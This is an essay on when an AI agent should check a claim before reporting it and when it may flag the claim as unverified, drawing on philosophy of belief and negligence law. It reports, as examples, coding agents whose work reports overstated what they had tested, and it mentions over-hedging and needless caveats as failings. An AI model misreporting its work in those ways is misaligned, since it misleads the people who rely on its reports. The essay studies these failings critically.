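# When an AI agent must check a claim and when it may flag it as unverified

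## The choice between checking a claim and flagging it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. When it finishes, it usually writes a report for the person who set the task. Some claims in that report rest on what the agent observed, while others rest on inference, an old document or the model's general knowledge. The agent can check a claim it did not observe to be true, include it with a note that nobody has confirmed it, state it without that note, or leave it out.

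People make this choice too, as when a mechanic either test-drives a car or tells the owner that she hasn't. But an agent may make it many times in a single job, usually with nobody watching, and neither checking everything nor flagging everything works. An agent that checked everything would rarely finish and would bother many third parties. An agent that flagged everything would produce reports in which the one important warning is hard to find among dozens of unimportant ones.

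### One repair, two claims

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its invoicing code because some invoices show wrong totals. The agent finds a faulty line and rewrites it. The same code also sends a file to a supplier. The supplier has since introduced a newer file format, but the agent leaves that part of the code alone. It now has two things to tell the user: that the fix works, and that the supplier still accepts the old format.

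The agent has confirmed neither claim. A one-minute test run would show whether the totals are now correct. Only the supplier can confirm the claim about the format, and an answer takes two days. The agent has the same four options for each claim.

| Option | "The fix works" | "The supplier still accepts the old file format" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The agent writes: "The fix works." | The agent writes: "The supplier still accepts the old format." |
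| Flag | The agent writes: "I rewrote the line that computes the totals. I have not run the code since." | The agent writes: "The supplier's guide from last year lists the old format. I have not asked whether that still holds." |
| Check | The agent runs the test for a minute and reports the result. | The agent writes to the supplier, waits two days and reports the answer. |
| Withholding | The agent describes the edit without claiming that it works, or keeps the new code out of use until a test has run. | The agent leaves the format out of its report, or sends no file until the supplier has answered. |

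A *check* (or verification) is an action that produces new evidence on whether a claim is true, such as running a test, opening a source or asking a third party. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning has not checked the claim, because it has gained no new evidence. A check may not settle whether the claim is true. A test on twenty sample invoices gives good evidence about similar invoices but weaker evidence about one in a foreign currency, so the agent still has to decide how to word what it found.

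A *flag* is a statement, placed alongside a claim, that nobody has checked the claim or some named part of it. The banner under a chat window warning that AI can make mistakes isn't a flag, because it applies equally to every sentence and so the reader can't learn from it whether anyone checked the claim about the file format. Words like "probably" and "should" aren't flags either. They express confidence, and a claim can be very likely true before anyone checks it or still doubtful afterward.

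*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the word "should" was not enough to flag an unverified claim. An agent had rebuilt a plugin for a program called OpenCode and tested it in isolation against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues propose wording that instead gives the test result, names the mock client, and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." With this flag, the user can see what the agent achieved and what remains unverified. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, mentions a similar practice in formal record-keeping, where evidence records list the claims they support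 and, separately, the claims they do not.

A *bare assertion* is a claim that the agent states without a flag, inviting the reader to rely on it. This is fine when the evidence is good enough. After a clean test run, the user needs to read "the fix works on the sample invoices", and further caveats would only get in the way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, lists adding needless disclaimers and checking in more than a simple task requires as faults of an over-cautious model.

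*Withholding* means leaving the claim out, or declining to act on it, until someone has checked it. An agent can do one without the other. If it doesn't mention the file format but lets the code go on sending the old files, it is acting on the claim without the user knowing that the question was open. Withholding can also leave out things that are true. Yang and colleagues discuss a report that overstated one of several changes, and point out that withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error but discard the real progress too.

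### Honesty and care

Suppose an agent writes "I have not run the code since," and that evening the company sends out four thousand invoices with totals that are still wrong. The agent told the truth, but the user could still complain that it flagged the code as untested instead of running an available test that took a minute.

That complaint is about *care*, which is a separate obligation from *honesty*. Honesty requires the agent to represent its evidence accurately, and care requires it to have enough evidence for how someone will use the claim. On the evening of the invoices, the agent flagged the claim accurately but didn't have enough evidence for its intended use. An agent can also meet the obligation of care and fail at honesty, for example by testing the totals thoroughly enough for the repair and then reporting that it tested the whole invoicing system.

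The philosopher Bernard Williams drew nearly the same line for human speakers in his last book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, where he treated truthfulness as two virtues, Sincerity and Accuracy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book explains that Sincerity means telling others what one in fact believes, and Accuracy means investigating and weighing the evidence carefully before believing it. The New York Review of Books describes Accuracy as a disposition to take care, which is the sense that matters for agents. Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, picks out Williams's idea that Accuracy involves an "investment" of effort, and adds that sincerity about one's beliefs is not much good if the beliefs are childish fantasies. The word "investment" is useful because an agent can put too much effort into checking a claim as well as too little. It is not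 obvious that an agent could likewise be too honest about its evidence.

Work on AI has mostly started from the question of honesty. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own inner judgment at the time it reports, and excludes omissions and differences in confidence. An agent that read through its repair, judged that the fix worked and reported this would have no honesty bug, whether or not it had run anything. But a reader who sees "the fix works" will probably assume that something ran. If nothing did, the report misrepresents the agent's evidence, even if the agent believes every word. *Claude's Constitution* covers such cases because it asks the model to avoid creating false impressions through misleading implication as well as false statements.

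Even the wider standard, however, concerns only the evidence the agent already has. *Truthful AI* (2021) identified a gap early on. It calls a system honest if the system avoids asserting anything it does not believe, but argues that honesty alone is too weak a standard, partly because a system might produce convenient falsehoods without contradicting its own beliefs. The paper adds the *negligent falsehood*, which it defines as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligence in this sense depends on how likely the statement was to be false and what the system was in a position to know, regardless of why the system made the statement.

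A *duty of inquiry* is an obligation to gather evidence before asserting or acting, in addition to being honest about the evidence one already has. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) places it among the "zetetic" norms (from the Greek for seeking), which govern when to investigate and when the evidence suffices to stop, and distinguishes these from norms on what a system may assert. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Among the virtues an AI agent ought to show, they list intellectual humility, which includes being open about the limits of one's knowledge, separately from truth-seeking, which includes looking for evidence against one's own view and cross-referencing sources. A system could therefore be excellent at admitting ignorance but have no tendency to try to resolve it.

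Anthropic's own rules are less clear about whether the duty to check a claim falls under honesty or under avoiding harm. The honesty section of *Claude's Constitution* describes honesty as partly a practice of continually tracking the truth, which suggests a duty to check. But the properties it lists concern mainly what the model asserts, how confident it sounds and what it discloses. A separate section on avoiding harm covers how severe a harm is, whether anyone can reverse it and how vulnerable the people involved are. In one of the document's examples, a model that explains what a tarot card means within the practice of tarot deceives nobody. A question about alternative medicine calls for more caution, which Anthropic attributes more to the principles on harm than to those on honesty. By the same reasoning, the duty to run the one-minute test would come mostly from what happens if the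 invoices are wrong.

A good objection to separating the two obligations so firmly is that a flag can sometimes satisfy both. How much care a claim needs depends on how someone will use it, and a flag can change that use. If the user reads "I have not run the code since" and therefore runs it before sending any invoices, nobody has relied on an untested claim. This objection seems right, and it is the best argument for flagging, but it holds only as far as the user notices the flag, understands it and can act on it. It doesn't hold when the agent itself acts on the claim, for example by sending the file to the supplier the night before the user reads the flag.

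### Why tools and unwatched work matter

A chatbot without tools that has no information on whether a supplier accepts a format can only say so. The flag is the best it can do. An agent in the same position can open the documentation, run the program or write to the supplier, and if it still doesn't know at the end of the job, that is often because it chose not to look. The idea of a negligent falsehood makes the difference plain. *Truthful AI* took GPT-3, a text generator, as its example of an existing system, and proposed that an assessment of negligence should consider what information the system had access to. Give the system a terminal and an email account, and it has access to a great deal more. The same false sentence about the invoices could then be an innocent error from a chatbot and a negligent one from an agent. (Many chatbots now search the web, so the boundary has blurred. What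 counts is the tools.)

Agents also report on work that nobody watched. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of a country can check the answer elsewhere, but the user of the invoicing agent has to dig through the agent's log, repeat the work or take the agent's word that the test ran. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes the main account of what it changed and established. In a sample of 435 such reports, they found false or unsupported claims in more than a third. Other agents may read these reports too, as when an agent resumes a long task from the record of an earlier session. Whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the steps, so a claim that gets past the first reader may never be checked again.

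### What the choice depends on

None of this yet settles how much evidence is enough, or who should gather it. Four considerations bear on that.

The *checking cost* includes the money, computation, time and attention a check uses, as well as its side effects. The test run takes a minute of computing, provided that it doesn't email invoices to real customers. Asking the supplier takes two days and some of a stranger's attention. It also reveals that the company still depends on the old format, which the company might have preferred to bring up at a time of its choosing.

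The agent weighs the resources a check would use against the *stakes*, the loss that follows if someone acts on the claim and it is false. The stakes depend more on how the claim is used than on how it is worded. "The fix works" has low stakes if the new code goes into a trial copy that a developer will review next week, and high stakes if the code will be used to send invoices tonight. Yang and colleagues likewise advise reviewers of agents' reports to match the depth of checking to the decision the report supports. With estimates of how likely the claim is to be wrong and how likely the check is to reveal the error, one can compare the resources and the stakes numerically.

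How useful a flag is depends on the user's expertise. A developer who reads that the agent has not run the code since the edit knows what could have gone wrong and which command to run. An office manager may take the same sentence for a formality, or may understand it but not know what to do next.

The remaining consideration is whether the user can practically check the claim, which is different from whether they have expertise. The developer may be on a train with no access to the company's systems. The office manager can't read code, so she depends on the agent for the fix, but she may be better placed than the agent to check the file format. She may have dealt with the supplier for ten years, and the supplier might well answer her letter and ignore one from an unfamiliar piece of software.

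These considerations hardly conflict in the case of the test run, because it takes so little effort that the agent might as well do it, whoever the user is. The decision about the supplier's format is harder. If the file has to go out tonight, there isn't time for a two-day check, the office manager can't resolve a flag by this evening either, and withholding the file means missing the deadline.

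## Why the duty to check would grow with the stakes and shrink with the cost

### The shipowner

The best-known argument for a duty of inquiry comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford. It describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very sound and has often needed repairs. People have hinted to him that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and by sailing day sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

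Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's belief was sincere, but he reached it by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

He judges people who skip an easy check the same way. In another of his examples, campaigners on an island publicly accuse members of a religious group of taking children from their guardians. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the campaigners could easily have learned this themselves if they had tried. Like the shipowner, they were sincere but had no right to their belief.

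Clifford mentions neither stakes nor cost in the rule he draws from these cases: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient. If a man says he is too busy to study a question, Clifford replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." An agent that took this literally could hardly start work, since every job rests on small assumptions about where the files are and which version of a program the company uses. But Clifford also thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because we get the evidence by acting and watching the result. The invoicing agent would do this if it ran its untested code on a trial copy.

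Clifford makes no exception for trivial beliefs because, he argues, each careless belief makes a person more credulous and makes the people around him more careless about what they tell him. This argument is weaker for an agent, because skipping one check doesn't usually change the underlying model. However, a careless note that the agent saves for later sessions can mislead whoever picks up the work.

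It is also unclear whether an AI system believes anything. Marchal and colleagues set that question aside on the ground that what matters for ethics and safety is a system's effect on people and other agents. If they are right, the duty should apply to what the agent asserts and does. Clifford considers this version of the duty when he imagines the shipowner saying that he is certain of his ship but still feels bound to have her examined before trusting so many lives to her. Clifford calls this right and necessary but not enough, because a man who has already made up his mind can't investigate fairly. For agents, the duty to examine may be enough, though an agent that has already concluded that its fix works may still investigate unfairly by choosing tests that the fix is likely to pass.

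The shipowner could have avoided wronging anybody by keeping the ship in port, so his case supports a duty to inspect *or* not sail. An agent can meet a duty of that form by withholding a claim, or by flagging it to someone who will hold off acting on it. A duty to check requires the further premise that somebody needs the voyage. The emigrants want to reach their new home, and the company wants its invoices to go out. An agent that returns untested code when a test would take a minute has done the job badly, even if it has put nobody at risk.

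### How much effort a question deserves

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams imagines a small society whose members depend on one another for information. As they become more reflective, they begin to weigh the value of information against the effort of acquiring it. Someone whom others trust to inform them will take the trouble to make reasonably sure that what he tells them is true, and Williams treats this as an investment made on someone else's behalf. That description fits an agent well, because the agent itself loses nothing if the invoices are wrong.

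Williams thinks that for most difficult questions, certainty is either impossible or would take an absurd amount of effort. Inquirers therefore leave some avenues unexplored, often without knowing which ones. This makes it hard for them to tell when they have done enough, and easy to convince themselves that they have when they stopped for some other reason. He counts laziness in checking and wishful thinking among the obstacles that the virtue of Accuracy has to overcome.

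The time, money or effort a check would take can be a good reason to stop and also a convenient excuse. I don't think any general principle separates the two, but an agent can help the user tell them apart by saying what the check would take. If it writes "I have not asked the supplier, because an answer would take two days", the user can decide whether two days was too long. An agent probably should have done the check if its reason would sound ridiculous, as in "I have not run the test, because it would take a minute".

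Checking can also go too far, and Levine calls this a sign of obsession when the statement's implications are unimportant. Williams gives no formula for how much to check, and warns that some rewards of inquiry, such as satisfied curiosity, are hard to count in a cost-benefit analysis. Those rewards seem to matter little for an agent working on someone else's invoices.

### Inductive risk

Clifford's case feels compelling partly because lives are at stake, but he doesn't explain how the stakes affect the amount of evidence we need. The philosopher Richard Rudner did in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we rightly want much more evidence for the hypothesis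 that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than for the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. For the repair, two correct sample invoices might be enough to accept that the fix works if the code is going into a trial copy, but too few if it will produce four thousand real invoices tonight. Rejecting a working fix also does harm, because the invoices then go out late. The case for caution therefore depends on the difference between the losses from the two mistakes, not just on high stakes on one side.

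Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. He argued that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold could suit them all. A similar argument supports flagging, because an agent rarely knows everyone who will read its report. If it writes "the totals were right on two sample invoices", each reader can apply their own threshold.

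Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report that a hypothesis is 90 percent probable, a scientist must accept that 90 percent is the right figure, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. Heather Douglas strengthened the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at earlier stages of research. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could report a probability, and counting more of them as showing tumours makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely.

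An agent makes decisions like these whenever it writes a flag. It chooses which sample invoices to run and decides whether a warning message counts as a failure, and a user who reads "the totals were right" normally sees none of these choices. I think Jeffrey is right that the agent should leave as much of the decision as it can to the reader, and Douglas is right that it can't leave all of it. So the stakes should influence how the agent gathers and interprets its evidence, as well as what it reports.

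### Whether stakes affect knowledge

A more radical view, which philosophers call *pragmatic encroachment*, is that high stakes can take away knowledge itself. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) uses a pair of cases adapted from Keith DeRose. In both, Hannah and her wife Sarah drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, see long queues and think of coming back on Saturday to deposit their pay. Hannah's evidence about the opening hours is also the same in both cases: she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. If they have a bill coming due and almost nothing in the account, and Sarah points out that banks change their hours, it seems natural for Hannah to admit that she doesn't know.

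Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009), give an argument that doesn't rest on anyone's reaction to a story. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can know something even though there is a small chance that she is wrong.
2. If she knows it, she may rely on it in deciding what to do.
3. Whether she may rely on it, given that small chance, depends on how much she would lose if she were wrong.

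It follows that two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because they differ in what they stand to lose. To avoid this conclusion, one has to reject a premise. Rejecting the first premise means accepting that we know almost nothing. The second is a version of the idea that knowledge is the norm of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lists this idea as one of the three most prominent proposals of its kind, along with knowledge as the norm of assertion and of belief.

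Opponents of encroachment usually reject the second premise. They hold that stakes change what a person should do but not what she knows. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who saw her patient that morning and knows which kidney is diseased, but should still look at the records before operating because removing the wrong one would be catastrophic. It sounds natural to say both that she knows and that she must check. The shipowner's imagined reply, that he was certain of his ship but would have it examined anyway, has the same structure.

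There is a little experimental evidence about checking. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student would have to proofread a paper before he knew it had no typos. The median answer was two when little depended on the paper and five when a great deal did. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) found much the same pattern when they replaced "knows" with "believes". People seem to expect more checking when the stakes are higher, whatever mental state the question mentions. This weakens the support that Pinillos's result seemed to give encroachment, but it fits the view that stakes affect what one should do.

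The two views differ over how an agent should word its reports. Suppose two sample invoices are enough for the agent to know that the fix works when little is at stake, and suppose a plain statement implies that the speaker knows. If encroachment is true, "The fix works" may be proper in a report about the trial copy but improper in one about tonight's invoices. If encroachment is false, the sentence is equally proper in both reports, but the higher stakes still mean that the agent should run more tests or hold tonight's invoices back.

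Encroachment also has an odd consequence for agents. On Stanley's version, the stakes that count are those of the person whose knowledge is in question. An agent has no overdue bill and no customers to lose, so it could quite easily know that the fix works. It could then pass that claim on to a user who has a great deal to lose and wouldn't know it on the same evidence. A defender could reply that the agent takes on the user's stakes along with the task, which seems sensible but adds to the theory.

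The agent doesn't need to settle this, because both sides agree that it should test further before four thousand invoices go out. And if it reports which tests it ran, the report stays accurate when someone forwards it to a reader with more at stake.

### Is failing to check a fault in reasoning?

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of failing it is when someone doesn't gather evidence. Many, especially those who think justified belief depends only on the evidence a person already has, treat gathering more as a practical or moral matter. On this view, the shipowner reasoned badly by believing something his evidence didn't support, and he committed a separate moral wrong by putting people's lives at risk.

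If we change the story, the owner might have no doubts, because every report he has seen says the ship is sound. But he has seen only those reports because he never sends anyone to look below the waterline. His belief fits his evidence, so has he reasoned badly, or only behaved badly? In *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* (2023), Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard argue that there are epistemic norms on collecting evidence. Their main argument is that we legitimately criticise people as thinkers for collecting it badly, and that this criticism isn't just moral disapproval.

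In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Jane Friedman imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. To find out, she must stand in the street and count. She also has excellent evidence about many other things around her, and ordinary norms permit her to form beliefs about them, but if she does, she will lose count. The norms of inquiry therefore conflict with the ordinary norms of belief, and she takes this as a reason to reconsider the ordinary ones. Her example illustrates that pursuing one question well means neglecting others.

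The dispute matters mainly when nothing is at stake. Suppose an agent mentions in passing that a supplier was founded in 1987, a date nobody will ever use, and could have confirmed it with a two-second search. If the norm is purely practical, it is hard to see what the agent did wrong by not checking. If there is also an epistemic norm, the agent may be a slightly worse inquirer even though nobody is worse off. When the stakes are high and the check is easy, the practical reason is enough by itself. When the burden of checking far outweighs the harm the error would do, even a defender of epistemic norms can agree that the agent should skip the check, all things considered. So a duty of inquiry for agents can rest on practical reasons alone. The epistemic norm, if there is one, would matter more for deciding which habits a developer should train into a model.

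### What a hedge changes

To *hedge* is to weaken one's commitment to a claim with words such as "probably" or "I think". Whether hedging can replace a check depends on what an unhedged claim commits the speaker to. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) made prominent the view that one should assert something only if one knows it. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle call this the Knowledge Norm of Assertion in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*. This norm would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any claim, and why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds strange.

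Others think an assertion commits the speaker to much less. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion Is Weak* that the basic norm is to say what you believe, and that belief requires only fairly low confidence. If they are right, an agent that thinks its fix will probably work may simply say that it works. But a user who takes this to mean the agent knows the fix works, and acts on it, will be badly misled. Philosophers who study assertion disagree about how much it commits a speaker to, so an agent shouldn't count on its readers to agree, which is another reason to state the evidence.

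Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* argues that a speaker who makes a plain statement signals by default that she knows it, and that a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. "I think the fix works" signals that the speaker thinks so. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* argues that a hedge also reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes which attitude the hearer has grounds to form. The hearer may have reason to treat the claim as likely without having reason to believe it outright. Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion* (2019) considers whether a hedged statement is still an assertion or some other kind of speech act.

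Both effects concern the relation between speaker and hearer, and neither makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose ten of every hundred repairs like this one are faulty. An agent that writes "I think this works" on all hundred still hands over ten faulty repairs. If it runs a test that catches nine of the ten and fixes those nine, one faulty repair is left. With a flag, the reader at least learns what evidence is missing, but all ten faulty repairs remain until somebody acts on it.

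When a speaker hedges a claim, the hearer has to take on whatever responsibility for it the speaker gives up. If she doesn't, nobody has taken responsibility for the claim. Hedging takes almost no effort and checking takes some, so an agent that learned mainly to avoid blame would hedge far more often than its users would want.

### Does a flagged falsehood count as negligent?

*Truthful AI*, which defined the negligent falsehood, comes close to combining the stakes and the cost of checking in one standard. The acceptable risk that a statement is false varies with context, and the paper suggests that users may want different standards for legal information and for television recommendations. Cost matters because a judgement of negligence should consider all the information that the system could *easily* access. The supplier's answer, two days away, would presumably not count. The result of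 a one-minute test plausibly would, although this stretches the wording a little, since the result doesn't exist until the agent runs the test.

So if the agent writes "The fix works" without running anything, and it doesn't work, the standard seems to apply. Flagging changes the verdict, since "I rewrote the line that computes the totals, and I have not run the code since" contains no false claim. "The fix works, but I have not run it" still contains one, but *Truthful AI* proposes splitting a long statement into claims and judging each in the context of the others, and it treats a falsehood as much less severe when the speaker notes uncertainty. Its proposal could even allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as the system adds that almost every scientist disagrees.

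A footnote in *Truthful AI* distinguishes *unconfident* claims from merely *probabilistic* ones. A system that confidently states a 72 percent probability implies that it has weighed the evidence and that there is little point in looking further, so the claim can still be negligent if the figure is badly wrong. An unconfident claim discourages the listener from relying on it too much and encourages her to look elsewhere. A good flag is an unconfident claim. If an agent says "There is a 90 percent chance that the fix works" without having run anything, its claim is only probabilistic.

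*Truthful AI* proposes judging negligence partly by comparing a statement with what other AI systems would say in the same situation. In its example, a system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have said something significantly more truthful, and "I don't know" counts as more truthful. This makes sense as a rule about false statements, but it doesn't distinguish good flags from lazy ones, because a system could pass every time by saying "I don't know" and never looking anything up.

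*Truthful AI* warns that caveats could surround every AI-produced statement, like the terms of service that nearly everyone ignores. It expects users to prefer systems that use fewer caveats, which would give developers a reason to build them. That pressure may well reduce the number of flags, but it doesn't ensure that the agent checks the claims instead. The agent could also leave a claim out, or state it more confidently and hope that it is true.

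Although four thousand wrong invoices followed, the agent's flag was accurate, so it did not negligently state a falsehood. To judge its failure to run the test, we need a standard for what a reasonably careful agent would have done. That standard is much closer to what a court means by negligence.

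## How the law decides when a disclaimer is enough

In law, people are negligent if they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and so cause a loss. Judges have to decide how much care was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeal about a barge that sank in New York harbour.

### The sunken barge

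In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of six barges so that the tug could reach another barge. The row broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one of the six, the *Anna C*, which was carrying flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it tipped over and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours.

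Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He found no general rule in a century of earlier decisions. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for skipping a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L.

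Hand thought careless work was quite likely in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. He held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

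The missing precaution in this case was a check. Hand didn't think the attendant could have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but the attendant could have gone below, found the hole and called for help. Hand also held that tying a barge up properly doesn't always excuse leaving it unattended. Similarly, editing the invoicing code carefully doesn't excuse an agent from running it.

We can apply Hand's formula to the invoicing agent with some invented figures. Suppose one repair in ten is faulty, and four thousand wrong invoices would cost the company $5,000. The expected loss is $500, and a one-minute test costs perhaps $1, so the agent should run it. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance that the supplier no longer accepts the old file format, and a rejected file would cost $3,000. The expected loss is $60. If waiting two days for an answer costs $400 in late fees, the agent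 doesn't have to ask under the formula. If a rejected file would cost $30,000 instead, the expected loss is $600 and the agent should ask.

The formula is less helpful when one precaution takes almost no effort. The agent can write a flag in a moment, so it usually should. Whether it must also run the test depends on how much of the $500 risk remains after the user reads the flag. English judges have faced a similar problem in cases about disclaimers.

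### The bank's reference

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, booked advertisements for its clients and was personally liable for the cost. In August 1958 it wanted to know whether one client, Easipower, could meet a debt of up to £9,000. As Campbell recounts in *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the agency's bank telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, and asked for a reference "without responsibility". Heller charged nothing for it and replied that the company was "considered good for its normal business engagements". The agency relied on the bank's references and lost £17,000 when Easipower later went into liquidation.

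The trial judge thought Heller had been careless, because Heller knew how precarious Easipower was and the reference didn't make this plain. But the judge believed the law gave no remedy for careless words unless the parties had a contract or a relationship of special trust. Nobody in the case disputed that people have a general duty to be honest in speech but no equally general duty to be careful. Fitzgerald's *Liability in Negligence for Statement* (1965) quotes Lord Devlin's summary of this starting point.

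The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963 (the standard law report appeared in 1964). The judges extended the duty of care to some people who give information or advice knowing that someone else is reasonably relying on their skill. The bank still won because it had disclaimed responsibility. Lord Devlin reasoned that people can't voluntarily accept a responsibility while declaring that they aren't accepting it.

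Lord Reid said that someone who knows another person is relying on them can stay silent, answer with a clear qualification, or simply answer. Anyone who simply answers accepts some responsibility for answering carefully. The judges quoted this passage again in *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, reported in Estates Gazette. An agent can similarly withhold a claim, flag it as unverified, or assert it without qualification. Lord Reid's point is that anyone who asserts a claim without qualification has a duty to check it first.

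But his "clear qualification" can be either a statement that the speaker accepts no responsibility or a statement that the answer was given "without that reflection or inquiry which a careful answer would require". Only the second is a flag. Heller's disclaimer was of the first kind, so the agency learned that it couldn't sue the bank, but not what the bank had looked into. The case is therefore better authority for disclaimers than for flags.

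*Hedley Byrne v Heller* is also weaker authority on carelessness than people usually suppose. Campbell argues that Heller wasn't negligent, and points out that the appeal judges never decided the question because the disclaimer made it unnecessary. Even without a disclaimer, the bank might have owed only a very limited duty. Lord Reid doubted that an inquirer could expect a full and objective answer from a banker, who also has duties to the customer. According to the case digest *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*, the Court of Appeal had held that a banker who gives a free reference needn't make outside inquiries, even if they would make the reference more reliable.

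### The surveyor and the chimney

Jean Smith wanted to buy a modest house in Norwich with a loan from a building society, the Abbey National. She paid the society £36.89 towards a valuation, and the society hired the surveyors Eric S Bush. She signed a form stating that the surveyors accepted no responsibility to her. Their report repeated this disclaimer in red lettering, valued the house at £16,500 and stated that no essential repairs were required. She relied on the report and bought the house for £18,000.

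The surveyor had noticed that someone had removed the first-floor chimney breasts, the brickwork that supports the chimneys, but he didn't check whether anything still held the chimneys up. Eighteen months later, bricks crashed through the roof into the main bedroom.

Lord Griffiths accepted that this disclaimer would have protected the surveyors under the older law, just as the bank's disclaimer had protected the bank. But Parliament had since passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which says that a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses only if this is reasonable. The House of Lords decided that the surveyors' disclaimer wasn't reasonable, and Mrs Smith kept her damages of a little under £4,400.

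The judges decided a second case with it. Mr and Mrs Harris had bought a small house in Kidderminster after a council surveyor valued it for their loan. Three years later they found that it was so unstable that one builder quoted £13,000 to make it safe and another refused the job. The Court of Appeal had ruled against them because it held that the council's disclaimer prevented any duty of care from arising, so the Act had nothing to apply to. The House of Lords rejected this reasoning because it would let any business escape the Act by announcing that it owed no duty. A judge must first decide whether there would have been a duty without the disclaimer, and then whether the disclaimer is reasonable.

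Lord Templeman added that the Court of Appeal had confused the surveyor's report with the work behind it. The surveyor had to be careful while inspecting the house, and if he had been, he wouldn't have made a careless statement afterward. In the same way, an agent that honestly flags a claim as unverified corrects its report but not the work behind it.

A flag might have served Mrs Smith much better than a disclaimer. Suppose the surveyor had written, "The chimney breasts on the first floor have been removed, and I have not checked what supports the chimneys." She would have known what could be wrong and could have asked a builder to look in the loft before she bought. All she learned from the disclaimer's red lettering was whom she couldn't sue. With a flag, the surveyor might still have been at fault, because he could easily have looked in the loft himself, but she would have had a fair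 chance of avoiding the loss.

### Lord Griffiths's four questions

Lord Griffiths listed four questions that a judge should always consider when deciding whether a disclaimer is reasonable. He didn't claim the list was complete, and he put the burden of proof on the surveyor. All four questions are also worth asking about an agent's flag.

*Did the parties have equal bargaining power?* Mrs Smith couldn't negotiate and had to accept the disclaimer to get the loan. A user who reads "I have not run the code since" may be in a much better position, because she can ask the agent to run it and have the result in a minute. But if the agent flags work it has already put into use, or if its maker has set it up not to run tests, the user has no more choice than Mrs Smith had.

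*Could the recipient practicably have got the advice elsewhere, given the cost and time?* The surveyors argued that Mrs Smith could easily have paid for her own survey. She answered that she would have been paying twice for the same advice, and that buyers of cheap houses often can't afford to. Lord Templeman noted that 90 percent of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and that surveyors knew it. The Harrises' form advised them to instruct their own surveyor, but the council's disclaimer still failed. So an agent that adds "please verify this independently" hasn't necessarily shifted the work to the user. The office manager might have to hire a developer to run the test, and she gave the job to an agent partly to avoid that.

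Lord Griffiths also considered the difficulty of the task. He thought that a disclaimer might be reasonable for very difficult or dangerous work with a high risk of failure, but a basic visual inspection was at the easy end of a surveyor's work. By this standard, an agent has little excuse for flagging a claim as unverified if a routine test could settle it, but it could reasonably flag a guess about whether the supplier will change its format next year.

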